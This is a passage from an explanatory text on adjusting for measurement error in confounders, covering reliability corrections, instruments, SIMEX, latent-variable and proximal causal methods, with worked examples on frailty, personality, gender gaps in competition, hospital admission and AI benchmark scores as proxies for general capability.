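Here L is the end of the adjusted slope's confidence interval nearest zero. Replacing L with the slope itself reduces the denominator to r(XY) and gives the simpler formula. The simpler formula gives the reliability at which the corrected estimate is zero, while the formula with L gives the reliability at which the estimate is significantly stronger than the expected effect.

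They apply it to a study of elderly patients with heart failure by Uchmanowicz and Gobbens, who concluded that frailty and depression are each independently associated with quality of life. Depression correlates at 0.66 with frailty and at −0.74 with mental quality of life, and frailty correlates at −0.68 with mental quality of life. For depression to be associated with mental quality of life beyond frailty, the frailty measure needs a reliability above 0.66 × 0.68/0.74, or 0.61. Using the end of the interval for depression's adjusted slope that is nearer zero, −0.31, raises the required reliability to 0.72. The table gives both thresholds for all four associations.

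| Predictor | Control | Quality of life | For a nonzero estimate | For a significant one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frailty | Depression | Physical | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Depression | Frailty | Physical | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Frailty | Depression | Mental | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Depression | Frailty | Mental | 0.61 | 0.72 |

Sorjonen and colleagues think the study's measures may well have been this reliable, but the evidence is weaker than the original tests against zero suggested. Pancost and Schaller (2021), in *Measuring Measurement Error*, examined 2,552 regressions from 323 papers in leading economics and finance journals and estimated that over 30% of the variation in the average regressor is noise, and above 95% for some proxies. That implies a typical reliability just below 0.7, which would fall short of the requirement in six of the table's eight cells. The regressors they studied were economic variables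 for which researchers had already found an instrument, so clinical questionnaires may be more reliable.

The formula covers only one confounder. Sorjonen and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation separately for each possible confounder, but several noisy controls can together leave a bias that none of these calculations would show.

### Varying the assumed reliability

When a construct is measured with a single survey question, the data contain no information about the question's reliability. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend running the correction over a range of assumed reliabilities and reporting where the conclusion changes. They use a structural equation model in which each construct has one indicator. The analyst fixes the indicator's error variance at (1 − λ) times its observed variance, where λ is the assumed reliability. This is the same quantity that the moment correction subtracts.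 For a score with a variance of 0.42 and an assumed reliability of 0.4, the error variance is about 0.25.

Westfall and Yarkoni illustrate the method with 604 residents of Eugene and Springfield, Oregon, who completed two personality questionnaires, the NEO and the HEXACO. The NEO measures five traits, and the HEXACO measures versions of the same five plus honesty-humility. For each shared trait, they tested whether the two versions separately predicted how often people said they used illegal drugs, varying the assumed reliability from 0.2 to 1.

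For extraversion, openness and conscientiousness, the NEO and HEXACO versions of a trait were never both significant predictors of drug use, whatever reliability was assumed. This fits the theory behind the questionnaires, in which the two versions are the same trait. In that theory, the NEO's neuroticism and the HEXACO's emotionality are different traits, and both predicted drug use as long as their reliabilities were at least 0.5, which is a safe assumption for long questionnaires.

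The other two results depended on the assumed reliabilities. The two versions of agreeableness were both significant only if their reliabilities were at least 0.92. Honesty-humility added to the five NEO traits only if reliabilities were at least 0.78. Because the questionnaires have many items, Westfall and Yarkoni could estimate the actual reliabilities. Their estimates for agreeableness were 0.73 and 0.79, well below the threshold. For the scores in the honesty-humility model, the estimates ranged from 0.66 to 0.79 and averaged 0.74, so the evidence that honesty-humility added anything was weak at best. When they assumed very low reliabilities, the model failed to converge or implied impossible correlations, for the same reason that the moment correction breaks down below 0.39 in the earlier example.

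### Repeated measurements as instruments

An analyst who measures the control twice can estimate its error. If Wa and Wb are two measurements of the same Z with independent errors, Z cancels out of their difference, and half the variance of the difference is the error variance of one measurement. The analyst can then use this estimate in the moment correction. Averaging the two measurements instead removes less of the bias, and in the running example it lowers the false slope from 0.115 to 0.069.

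Economists usually take another route and use one measurement as an instrument for the other. An instrument is a variable that is related to the true predictor but unrelated to the error in its measurement. The procedure, two-stage least squares, works as follows:

1. Regress Wa on Wb and X, and keep the predicted values.
2. Regress Y on X and those predicted values.

The error in Wa is unrelated to Wb, so the predictions contain none of it. In the two equations, the procedure replaces var(W) with cov(Wa, Wb), which equals var(Z) because the two measurements share only Z. In the example, this changes 1.25 back to 1.00, and the slope of X is zero.

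The analyst could just as well use Wa as the instrument for Wb, and in a finite sample the two choices give different estimates. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, developed obviously related instrumental variables (ORIV), which combines the two. It stacks two copies of the data, uses a different measurement as the instrument in each, and estimates one set of slopes from both. Because every participant appears twice, the analyst has to cluster the standard errors by participant.

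All these methods assume that the errors in the two measurements are independent. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, the errors are correlated. According to Healy's lecture slides in *ExpEcon Methods* (2026), Gillen and colleagues recommend using different numbers in the two versions of a task, changing the grid of possible answers and placing the versions in different parts of the study.

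These precautions do not help with a distortion that is the same each time a person is measured. In the earlier example of this, repeated scores correlate at 0.9 but λ is only 0.5. With δ = 0.7 and γ = 0.5, the uncorrected false slope is 0.232. Using one measurement as an instrument for the other, or correcting with a reliability of 0.9, lowers it only to 0.214.

### Regression calibration, SIMEX and overimputation

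Regression calibration replaces each noisy value with the best available estimate of the true one. In its usual form it has three steps:

1. In a subsample with an accurate measurement of Z, or with repeated measurements, estimate how Z depends on W and all the other predictors.
2. Use this equation to predict Z for everyone in the study.
3. Regress Y on X and the predicted values, and repeat the whole procedure on resampled data to get standard errors.

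In the running example, the prediction is 0.23X + 0.67W, and the regression in the third step gives X a slope of zero. If the analyst leaves X out of the prediction, the predicted value is 0.8W, which is just the original control rescaled, so the false slope stays at 0.115. The main assumptions are that the error is non-differential and that the relationship in the subsample holds in the whole study. In linear regression, the method gives the same result as the moment correction when both use the same information, but in logistic regression it is only an approximation.

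Simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, makes the problem worse in a controlled way and then works backwards. The analyst needs a figure for the error variance and proceeds as follows:

1. Add computer-generated noise to W, so that the total error variance is 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 times the original. Run the regression many times at each level and average the slopes.
2. Plot the slope of X against the amount of error and fit a curve.
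3. Extend the curve back to an error variance of zero and read off the slope.

In the example, the slope of X is 0.115 with the original error and rises to 0.148, 0.173, 0.193 and 0.208 as the noise grows. A straight line fitted to these five points gives 0.075 at zero error, and a quadratic curve gives 0.035. Only a curve of the right shape, in this case a hyperbola, gives the true value of zero. The SIMEX estimate therefore depends on the chosen curve as well as on the error variance. SIMEX is useful for complicated models because the analyst only has to rerun the original analysis. Miles and colleagues mention a version by Lockwood and McCaffrey for estimating treatment effects, which assumes that the error is normally distributed.

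Blackwell, Honaker and King (2015), in *A Unified Approach to Measurement Error and Missing Data*, treat a noisy value as a partly missing one. Their method combines each noisy value with a prediction from the person's other data. The smaller the value's error variance, the more weight it gets. The method then draws about five plausible values for each noisy one, producing about five complete data sets. The analyst runs the same analysis on each data set and averages the results. The method can handle random error in several variables at once, using error variances that the analyst knows, assumes or estimates.

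Miles and colleagues propose a test for an effect of X on Y that does not require knowing the size of the measurement error. If X has no effect on Y, then Y is a noisy measure of the confounder, with an error unrelated to X, and can serve as an instrument for W in a regression of X on the confounder. X, W and Y alone don't provide enough information to test this hypothesis, so Miles and colleagues add accurately measured covariates and check whether the resulting extra equations are consistent with each other. The method tests whether X has an effect but does not estimate its size, and it assumes that X depends linearly on the true confounder.

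### The cost in precision

Removing the bias makes the estimate less precise. The table shows large-sample results for the running example with 1,000 observations and normally distributed variables. Standard errors are in brackets. A perfectly measured control would give an estimate of 0 with a standard error of 0.038.

| Method | Control's reliability 0.8 | Control's reliability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
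| Ordinary regression | 0.115 (0.036) | 0.261 (0.032) |
| Moment correction, reliability known | 0 (0.045) | 0 (0.078) |
| One measurement as instrument | 0 (0.044) | 0 (0.073) |
| ORIV | 0 (0.042) | 0 (0.063) |

As a control becomes less reliable, ordinary regression becomes more biased but appears more precise, while the corrected estimates become less certain. To match the precision of a perfect control, the moment correction needs 1.4 times as many observations at a reliability of 0.8 and 4.1 times as many at 0.4. Regression calibration loses as much precision as the moment correction here, plus any lost to uncertainty in the prediction equation. SIMEX with a quadratic curve usually has a smaller standard error, but only because it corrects less. In multiple overimputation, the added uncertainty appears as variation in the estimates across the five data sets.

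Uncertainty about the reliability also makes the corrected slope less precise. If the reliability estimate of 0.8 has a standard error of 0.05, the standard error of the corrected slope rises from 0.045 to about 0.062. Only a better study of the measure itself, not a larger main sample, can reduce this added uncertainty.

Westfall and Yarkoni used simulations to estimate how many people a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect after correcting for measurement error. The predictor was measured without error and correlated at 0.7 with the confounder, which had its own strong effect on the outcome.

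| True partial correlation | Perfect control | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80 | 180 | 1,200 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 400 | 2,300 |
| 0.1 | 800 | 1,600 | tens of thousands |

Even with correction, the false-positive rate rose to as much as 10% at a reliability of 0.4. Lowering the confounder's two links from 0.7 to 0.3 greatly reduced the number of extra people that correction required. At a reliability of 0.8, it then required no more people than a perfect control, and at 0.4 the numbers rose only to 110, 300 and 1,000.

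Because correction adds variance, a biased estimate can be closer to the truth than a corrected one. In *Embrace the Noise*, Dong and Millimet (2023) compare ordinary regression with instrumental-variable estimation and argue that ignoring error in a covariate is sometimes acceptable. In the running example, ordinary regression has the smaller average squared error only in samples below about 55. Its bias stays the same as the sample grows, while the extra variance from correction shrinks, so the case for correction is strongest in large studies.

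### The gender gap in willingness to compete

Economists have argued over a finding that depends heavily on noisy controls. In a 2007 experiment by Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund, people solved addition problems and chose between a fixed amount per correct answer and a tournament that paid only the best performer in a group of four. Women chose the tournament less often than men, and many later experiments found the same.

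Van Veldhuizen (2017), in *Gender Differences in Tournament Choices*, lists three possible reasons for the gap: women may be less willing to take risks, less confident of winning, or less fond of competition itself. In the 2007 experiment, 75% of men and 43% of women thought they were the best in their group. Niederle and Vesterlund controlled for measures of risk attitude and beliefs, and attributed the remaining 43% of the gap to competitiveness. Across the experiments van Veldhuizen collected, an average of 69% of the gap remained. Researchers in these studies know each participant's gender almost without error but measure risk attitude and confidence roughly, and this combination leaves the most residual confounding.

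Gillen and colleagues re-examined the gap with data from the Caltech Cohort Study, which repeatedly surveys Caltech students and pays them according to their choices. The survey measured risk attitude and confidence in several ways. For example, students divided tokens between a safe option and a risky project, chose between lotteries, and guessed how well they had done on a short reasoning test. Healy's slides give the results for 783 students.

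| Controls | Coefficient for being male |
|---|---|
| None | 0.19 |
| One measure each of risk attitude and confidence | 0.11 |
| A different measure of each | 0.048 |
| 6 measures of risk attitude and 12 of confidence | 0.050 |
| Five principal components of the measures | 0.041 |
| Controls with duplicates as instruments | 0.0063 |

A coefficient of 0.19 means that men were 19 percentage points more likely to compete. The second and third rows also include controls for the students' performance and guessed rank in the tournament. Only the first two coefficients were statistically significant, so two reasonable choices of controls led to opposite conclusions about whether a gap remains. The added controls were statistically significant in both cases, so their significance did not show that they had captured the whole trait.

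Adding many measures works partly like averaging, but an analyst cannot tell how many are enough. Principal components, weighted combinations that summarise the measures, reduce the number of controls but leave some of the noise. Gillen and colleagues prefer instruments wherever duplicate measurements are available, because instruments need only two measurements of each control.

The near-zero estimate does not prove that men and women like competition equally, because instruments widen the margin of error. The duplicates also correct only for errors that change between versions of a task. After correction for error, the project task and a menu of lotteries correlated at 0.71, up from 0.47. But a list of lottery choices and students' own ratings of their willingness to take risks correlated at only 0.19, up from 0.13. At least one of these must be a poor proxy for risk attitude, however consistently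 students answer. A poor proxy would normally leave too much of the gap unexplained, so it is unlikely to explain why the gap disappeared. A more serious concern is that a taste for competition might raise people's stated confidence. Controlling for confidence would then remove part of what the researchers wanted to measure.

Van Veldhuizen avoided regression controls by changing the experiment. He had 70 men and 70 women in Berlin choose between 50 cents per correct answer and a tournament that paid the winner 2 euros per answer. He also offered them the same choice with a lottery in place of the tournament, which removed the competition. The lottery paid the same prize, and each participant's chance of winning it matched their own estimate of their chance of winning the tournament. If a dislike of competition causes the gap between men's and women's choices, the gap should shrink when the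 lottery replaces the tournament.

The gap did not shrink, and Van Veldhuizen attributed 48% of it to confidence, 28% to risk attitude, 37% to the two in combination and −13% to competitiveness. Using his own data and those of seven earlier experiments, he calculated that regression controls overstate the role of competitiveness by about 50 percentage points. His design assumes that only the competition makes people treat a chance of winning a tournament differently from the same chance in a lottery. The exact shares are also uncertain, because the experiment had only 140 participants. But the design does not share the weaknesses of instruments, so it independently supports Gillen and colleagues' result.

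Apicella, Demiral and Mollerstrom take the two studies as evidence that risk attitude and confidence may explain all or most of the gap. But researchers have found a gap even among people who judged their own rank correctly. Harrison, Ross and Swarthout (2026), in *Gender, Confidence, and the Mismeasure of Intelligence, Competitiveness, and Literacy*, question how researchers measure confidence. In an earlier draft, they report that women did much better than men on an intelligence test that paid people for expressing their confidence accurately, and reject the idea that women lack the confidence to compete. If they are right, the usual questions may measure something other than confidence, and asking them twice would not reveal the problem.

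## Latent-variable models and multiple proxies

Several different proxies of one confounder can replace outside knowledge about measurement error. The proxies can differ in scale and accuracy, because the correlations between them show how much of each proxy's variation comes from the confounder.

### Recovering a loading from three correlations

Suppose a survey records family income, parents' education and parents' occupation as three proxies, or indicators, of socioeconomic status Z. With every variable scaled to a variance of 1, the measurement model is

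W₁ = ℓ₁Z + e₁

W₂ = ℓ₂Z + e₂

W₃ = ℓ₃Z + e₃

The coefficient ℓ is the indicator's loading. The errors are independent of Z and of each other. A standardised loading is the correlation between the indicator and the construct, and can be read as the square root of the indicator's reliability (Kenny, 2011, *Single Latent Variable Model*), so the reliability λ₁ is ℓ₁² and the error variance is 1 − ℓ₁².

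Any two indicators correlate only because both depend on Z, so r₁₂ = ℓ₁ℓ₂, r₁₃ = ℓ₁ℓ₃ and r₂₃ = ℓ₂ℓ₃. Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third cancels ℓ₂ and ℓ₃:

ℓ₁² = r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃

If the correlations are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, income has a reliability of 0.56 × 0.48/0.42 = 0.64 and a loading of 0.8. The same calculation gives education a reliability of 0.49 and occupation 0.36.

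We can then use the loadings to calculate how Z correlates with other variables. If income correlates at 0.56 with a predictor X and at 0.40 with an outcome Y, dividing by income's loading of 0.8 gives correlations of 0.7 and 0.5 for socioeconomic status. If X and Y correlate at 0.35, which is 0.7 × 0.5, socioeconomic status explains the whole association, and the slope of X is zero after controlling for it. An ordinary regression that controls for income gives X a slope of 0.18, and controlling for all three indicators only reduces the slope to 0.13.

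An accurately measured predictor can replace a third indicator, because it also correlates with the proxies only through Z. Education correlates at 0.49 with X, so income's reliability is 0.56 × 0.56/0.49, again 0.64. Pearl (2012) uses this fact in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference* to estimate an effect from two proxies, though the printed formula swaps two of the covariances.

### A small structural equation model

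Usually the predictor is a construct as well. A structural equation model then combines measurement equations for both constructs with a regression between them:

X₁ = m₁X + d₁, X₂ = m₂X + d₂, X₃ = m₃X + d₃

W₁ = ℓ₁Z + e₁, W₂ = ℓ₂Z + e₂, W₃ = ℓ₃Z + e₃

Y = τX + γZ + u

X and Z correlate at δ. The model implies a value for every correlation in the data, such as m₁ × δ × ℓ₁ for the correlation between X₁ and W₁. Software searches for the loadings and coefficients that bring the implied correlations closest to the observed ones.

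The seven observed variables have 21 correlations, and the model has nine unknowns: six loadings, δ, τ and γ. This leaves 12 degrees of freedom, so a poor fit to the correlations can show that the model is wrong. With only three indicators of a single construct, this check is impossible because three loadings can reproduce almost any three correlations.

The model also estimates δ directly, which is a better test of whether two constructs are distinct than a pair of significant coefficients. *Ant colony optimization for parallel test assembly* describes three 12-item scales whose total scores correlated at only 0.62 to 0.64 among 804 people. When the researchers modelled each scale as a separate factor, the estimated correlations between the factors were 1.01 to 1.04. Fixing them at exactly 1 did not significantly worsen the fit (p = 0.37), so the scales ranked people differently only because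 of measurement error.

### The personality reanalysis

Westfall and Yarkoni used data from 604 people in Eugene and Springfield, Oregon, to show how often the choice of model changes a conclusion. The participants had reported how often they did 400 things, such as playing chess or yelling at a stranger, and other researchers had grouped these into 60 kinds of behaviour. Westfall and Yarkoni analysed each kind twice, once with ordinary regression on total questionnaire scores and once with a structural equation model that used the individual items as indicators.

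| Comparison | Ordinary regression | Structural equation model |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion, conscientiousness and openness, NEO and HEXACO versions | Both versions seemed to contribute separately to many behaviours | Almost no separate contributions |
| NEO neuroticism and HEXACO emotionality | Separate contributions to many behaviours | Much the same |
| Agreeableness, NEO and HEXACO versions | Separate contributions to many behaviours | NEO often added to HEXACO, but HEXACO rarely added to NEO |
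| Honesty-humility, beyond the five NEO traits | Added to the prediction of some behaviours | Much the same |

The regression would have supported the claim that the two questionnaires measure two kinds of extraversion, contrary to the theory behind them. The two methods agreed on neuroticism and emotionality, which are different traits in that theory, and on honesty-humility, which the HEXACO added. The correction therefore removed the implausible findings and left most of the plausible ones, although honesty-humility's contribution to drug use in particular was weak.

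The near absence of separate contributions is weaker evidence that the two versions of extraversion are identical. A latent model has wider margins of error than a regression, especially when the constructs overlap this much, so it could easily miss small differences. Testing whether the two factors correlate at 1 would address the question more directly. Participants also rated their own behaviour, so someone who wanted to look honest could distort both the questionnaire and the behaviour ratings, which could produce some of the increments that remained.

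### People and indicators

According to Westfall and Yarkoni's power figures, when a confounder correlates at 0.7 with the predictor, 604 people are enough to detect a partial correlation of 0.2 if the control has a reliability of 0.8, but far too few if its reliability is 0.4. These figures assume that the predictor is measured without error, that there is one confounder, and that the analyst knows the control's reliability. Relaxing any of these assumptions generally increases the required sample size.

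Asking each person more questions can substitute for recruiting more people. Six parallel items, each with a reliability of 0.4, make a scale with a reliability of 0.8, so detecting a partial correlation of 0.2 takes either 2,300 people who answer one question or 400 who answer six. The total number of answers is about the same, but only the longer questionnaire lets the analyst estimate the reliability.

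Hayduk and Littvay argue that one or two good indicators per construct are often enough, and that more than three are rarely worthwhile, because long lists of indicators limit how many constructs a model can include. Using fewer indicators to make room for more confounders is reasonable when an important confounder would otherwise be missing, but if a construct has only one indicator, the researcher must again assume that indicator's reliability.

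### Matrix adjustment

Structural equation models usually assume linear relationships. For categorical variables, Greenland and Timothy Lash described a method in 2008 that works directly with the counts. It requires the proxy's error rates and assumes that they don't depend on the treatment or outcome.

The earlier example of influenza vaccination can illustrate it. Half of the patients are frail, doctors vaccinate 80% of the frail patients and 20% of the others, and an indicator in the medical records flags 90% of frail patients and 5% of the others. Suppose also that 20% of frail patients and 4% of the others die, with or without the vaccine. The records of 10,000 patients would then show:

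| | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Flagged patients | 3,650 | 1,100 |
| All deaths | 840 | 360 |
| Deaths of flagged patients | 722 | 188 |

The death rate is 9.6 percentage points higher among the vaccinated. Adjusting for the flag in the ordinary way reduces the difference to 3.6 points, all of it spurious.

Matrix adjustment first works out how many patients in each group are really frail. Flagged patients consist of 90% of the frail and 5% of the rest, so

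frail = (flagged − 0.05 × total) / 0.85

This gives 4,000 frail patients among the vaccinated, 800 of whom died, and 1,000 among the unvaccinated, 200 of whom died, so the death rate among frail patients is 20% in both groups. The remaining patients have a death rate of 4% in both groups, so the vaccine has no effect. With more categories, the analyst puts the error probabilities into a matrix and inverts it. If the error rates depend on treatment or outcome, the analyst uses a separate matrix for each combination of the two.

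Pearl calls this kind of recovery effect restoration. It works without establishing which individual patients are frail. He prefers to start from the chance that a frail patient is flagged, because this carries over between populations better than the chance that a flagged patient is frail. In the example, 95% of flagged patients are frail. With the same indicator, that share would fall to about 67% if only 10% of the population were frail.

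The divisor 0.85 is 1 minus the two error rates. If the error rates add up to 1, the indicator carries no information and the calculation is impossible. Some wrong assumptions about the error rates give impossible results. An analyst who thought that the indicator flagged only 80% of frail patients would calculate 907 deaths among frail vaccinated patients, more than the 840 deaths in the whole vaccinated group. But an analyst who thought that it wrongly flagged 10% of the other patients, instead of 5%, would see no sign of the mistake and would conclude that vaccination lowers the death rate by 2.4 points.

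### Two proxies with unknown error rates

In *Measurement bias and effect restoration in causal inference*, Kuroki and Pearl (2014) derived conditions under which proxies can restore an effect without any external study. Their method uses two proxies to work out the error rates and then applies matrix adjustment. In *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, Wang Miao, Zhi Geng and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen showed that the analyst can skip working out the error rates, and that the effect may be recoverable even when the error rates are not. Researchers now call this approach proximal causal inference.

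The causal diagram has these arrows:

X ← Z → Y, X → Y

V ← Z → W

V is a proxy that may also influence the treatment X, and W is a proxy that may also influence the outcome Y. The method needs two independence conditions:

- Among people with the same value of the confounder Z, W is unrelated to V and to X.
- Among people with the same Z and the same treatment, V is unrelated to Y.

In the vaccination example, W can be the flag in the records, and V can be whether the patient has help with shopping. Suppose 90% of frail patients and 40% of the others have this help. The analyst knows only the figures in this table, not the error rates of either proxy.

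| Group | Patients | Flagged | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated, with help | 4,000 | 81.5% | 18.4% |
| Vaccinated, without help | 1,000 | 39.0% | 10.4% |
| Unvaccinated, with help | 2,500 | 35.6% | 9.76% |
| Unvaccinated, without help | 2,500 | 8.4% | 4.64% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 47.5% | 12.0% |

To estimate the death rate if everyone were vaccinated, the analyst weights the two vaccinated groups so that together they are as frail as the whole population. Frailty is unobserved, but W depends on frailty alone, so a mixture with the same share of flagged patients as the population also has the same share of frail patients. Weights of 0.2 for the first group and 0.8 for the second match the population's flagged share, 0.2 × 81.5 + 0.8 × 39.0 = 47.5%. The same weights give a death rate of 0.2 × 18.4 + 0.8 × 10.4 = 12%.

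Both unvaccinated groups have a smaller share of flagged patients than the population, so the analyst has to extrapolate. The weights are 1.4375 and −0.4375, and the death rate is again 12%, so vaccination has no effect. Ordinary adjustment for both proxies would have left a false difference of 2.9 percentage points.

The weights exist only if V and W are associated within each treatment group. If patients with and without help were flagged equally often, no mixture could match the population. An analyst can check for the association in the data. A weak association is also a problem because it makes the weights large, which magnifies sampling error.

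For a confounder with k categories, the corresponding rank condition requires the groups defined by V to give k distributions of W, none of which is a weighted sum of the others, even when negative weights are allowed. For continuous variables, the analogous completeness condition requires V to contain some information about every way the confounder can vary. Suppose the confounder is body weight, and V records how far patients are from a normal weight but not whether they are above or below it. If the two directions are equally common at every distance, V contains no information about the direction, and the condition fails.

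With normally distributed variables and linear relationships, the method needs only two regressions. In the earlier example, income can serve as V and education as W. Regressing the outcome on X and income gives slopes of 0.184 for X and 0.297 for income. Regressing education on X and income gives slopes of 0.257 and 0.416. X does not affect parents' education, so its slope of 0.257 can only be residual confounding. Multiplying that slope by the ratio of the income slopes, 0.297/0.416, converts the confounding to the scale of the outcome. The result is 0.184, the entire slope of X in the first regression. Subtracting it leaves an estimated effect of zero, which is also the estimate from two-stage least squares with income as an instrument for education.

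### Proxies coarser than the confounder

Two binary proxies may not be enough if frailty has more than two levels. Suppose it has three equally common levels, and doctors vaccinate 20% of patients at the lower two levels and 80% at the highest. The death rate is 2% at the lower two levels and 20% at the highest, and vaccination has no effect on it. Each proxy is positive for 10% of patients at the lowest level, 50% at the middle and 90% at the highest. The unadjusted difference in death rates between vaccinated and unvaccinated patients is 10 percentage points, and the two-proxy method reduces it to 2.9. Some bias remains because, with three levels, groups of patients with the same share positive on a proxy can have different shares at the highest level of frailty.

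Both proxies need at least as many categories as the confounder for the effect to be identifiable in general. An analyst cannot learn from a binary flag how many categories the confounder has. Miao and colleagues show that if only V has too few categories, an analyst may still be able to test whether the treatment has any effect.

The test works because, without an effect, outcomes can differ between groups only because of the confounder, and W tracks these differences. In the table of four groups, mortality is 0.19 percentage points higher for each additional percentage point of patients flagged, and all four groups lie on a straight line. If vaccination prevented deaths, the vaccinated groups would generally fall off the line through the unvaccinated ones. The test needs more combinations of V and X than categories of W. For a confounder with three levels, a three-level W and a binary V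 and X are just enough.

### Indicators that share error

All these methods assume independent errors, and even a small violation can matter. Suppose the same parent reports income and education and tends to exaggerate both, which raises their correlation from 0.56 to 0.66. The three-correlation formula then estimates the reliability of income as 0.75 instead of 0.64, and that of occupation as 0.31 instead of 0.36. Using the income estimate to correct a regression that controls for income leaves X with a false slope of 0.09, about half the uncorrected bias. With occupation as the control, the correction overshoots and gives −0.15. The two-proxy calculation with income and education also gives 0.09.

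An analyst who suspects that this pair of indicators shares error can let their errors correlate in the model and estimate the loadings from the other correlations. With X again in place of the second indicator, income's reliability is then 0.48 × 0.56/0.42 = 0.64. According to Kenny, each indicator needs at least one other indicator, not necessarily of the same construct, with which it shares no error.

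No such remedy exists when every indicator contains the same distortion. In the earlier example of a stable distortion, repeated scores correlated at 0.9 although λ was 0.5. If three indicators share a distortion of that size, the formula gives each a reliability of 0.9. The common factor is then the construct plus the distortion, and the correlations between the indicators cannot separate the two. Several questionnaires filled in by the same person can have this problem, and adding more of them does not help.

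### A wrong factor structure

A factor model also assumes that the construct causes the indicators. Socioeconomic status may violate this assumption, since a pay rise arguably raises a family's status rather than resulting from it. Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom (2019) found in *Worse than measurement error* that using a common factor model where it does not apply can severely bias the estimated relations between constructs, even when the model fits the data perfectly.

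This can happen, for example, if socioeconomic status is simply the average of income, education and occupation, each recorded without error and correlating at 0.5 with the other two. As before, status correlates at 0.7 with X and 0.5 with Y, and X has no effect on Y. An ordinary regression that controls for the three variables gives X the correct slope of zero. A factor model treats whatever the three variables don't share as error, so it gives each a reliability of 0.5 and corrects for error that doesn't exist. It estimates a slope of −0.34 for X, while reproducing every correlation in the data exactly.

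No fit statistic can detect this mistake. Rhemtulla and colleagues conclude that researchers need both theoretical and statistical reasons for a measurement model. They also report that simple composites sometimes perform better. A researcher who is unsure which structure is right can compare the two estimates.

### Factor scores

Some researchers fit a factor model, calculate a score for each person and enter it in an ordinary regression as if it were the construct. The score is still a noisy proxy. In the example with reliabilities of 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36, the best weighted combination of the three indicators has a reliability of 0.77, and controlling for it leaves the slope of X at 0.13. Pearl shows that, in a linear model, no rescaling of the proxy can make ordinary adjustment correct. The score becomes usable if researchers also use X to calculate it, as they do for the prediction in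 regression calibration.

Cole and Preacher (2014) report that researchers very often fit networks of regressions to observed scores without correcting for measurement error. The resulting bias gets worse as models grow. In the 91 studies with available figures, those with more variables also tended to include less reliable measures (r = −0.31).

### Impossible estimates

A latent model fitted to too few cases may return impossible values. In a sample of 50 people, true correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42 could easily come out as 0.64, 0.56 and 0.34, since each differs by less than one standard error. The formula then gives the first indicator a reliability of 1.05 and a negative error variance, which is known as a Heywood case. *Maximum Softly Penalized Likelihood in Factor Analysis* lists outliers, missing data and a wrong model among the other causes, so a larger sample does not always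 fix the problem.

In simulations with 450 observations per data set, *Algorithmic jingle jungle* found that Heywood cases were most common when factors were highly correlated, loadings were low or uneven, and each factor had few indicators. These conditions also led the analysis to assign indicators to the wrong factors. The latent-variable correction is therefore least stable when constructs are highly correlated, which is also when ordinary regression leaves the most confounding.

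### Admission to hospital for chest pain

Kottler and Cochran (2026) compared several of these methods in *A proxy-based approach for unmeasured confounding in electronic health records research*. Their own method fits a factor model to the proxies and the treatment, predicts the confounders from both, and controls for the predictions. In simulations, its accuracy improved markedly as the number of proxies per confounder rose from one to three. Proximal causal inference matched its accuracy at about eight proxies per confounder.

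They also tested the method with variables that were not proxies. When they used real confounders as proxies, the method's estimates had the right sign and order of magnitude on average, but ordinary adjustment was less biased. The true effect was 0.3, and the method's estimate was off by at least 1 in 25 of 1,000 trials. Errors that large occurred in 71 trials when they used instruments, which influence the treatment but are unrelated to the confounder.

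They then studied 7,081 emergency visits to a Boston hospital by people aged 65 or over with chest pain. They asked whether admission changes the risk of being readmitted or dying within 30 days. Doctors tend to admit sicker patients, and the records measure illness only through proxies such as heart rate, blood pressure and an urgency rating.

| Method | Estimated effect of admission, in percentage points | 95% interval |
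|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 11.3 | 9.7 to 13.0 |
| Ordinary regression | 7.4 | 5.2 to 9.5 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 64.8 | −33.6 to 163.7 |
| Factor model, then regression | −2.1 | −19.2 to 10.9 |

Proximal causal inference gave estimates between 4.4 and 17.2 points, with a median of 8.9, depending on which four of the eight proxies served as V and which four as W. If every split satisfied the independence conditions, the estimates would differ only because of sampling error.

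Kottler and Cochran prefer their negative estimate because it agrees better with earlier studies and with what clinicians expect. But the estimate's interval also includes 7.4, the ordinary regression's estimate, so the data do not show that admission helps, or even that the two methods disagree. The proxies may also share error, since systolic and diastolic blood pressure usually come from the same reading. Kottler and Cochran acknowledge that only a randomised trial could validate their estimate.

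## Benchmarks as proxies for AI capabilities

A benchmark scores many AI models on the same questions or tasks. Researchers often treat the score as the capability itself, so they consider a model that does well on a mathematics benchmark good at mathematical reasoning. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users care whether a system can do mathematics, and that any single benchmark is only an indicator of this.

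Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined twelve benchmarks from a public leaderboard and found that all 66 pairs correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. General capability is the common factor behind such correlations, and it confounds almost any comparison between benchmarks. For example, a creativity test will predict how well models write fiction if both scores rise as models become more capable. Researchers therefore try to control for general capability. Since they cannot observe it, they use a benchmark score, parameter count or release date as a proxy.

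### What each control leaves behind

How well these controls work depends on λ, their squared correlation with general capability. Published figures allow a rough estimate for each.

If one factor explains all the correlations among Zhu's twelve benchmarks, and each benchmark reflects it equally well, then λ equals the correlation between any two of them. A typical benchmark would have a λ of about 0.79.

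A model's parameter count, the number of adjustable values in its network, is the usual measure of its size. Zhu cites a study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, in which the general factor correlated with parameter count at about 0.6, so λ is about 0.36. Kearns's data suggest a higher value. According to Zhu, the average correlation among Kearns's test scores fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after he removed what model size predicts. If size affects the scores only through one general factor, this drop implies that size explains about 48% of that factor's variance.

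Companies mostly do not publish parameter counts for their most advanced models, so Zhu uses release dates instead. A straight-line fit on release date explains 48% of the variance in the leading factor of the twelve benchmarks.

The table applies the residual-bias formula to a predictor that correlates at 0.7 with general capability.

| Control | Estimated λ | Share of confounding left |
|---|---|---|
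| Parameter count | 0.36 to 0.48 | 68% to 78% |
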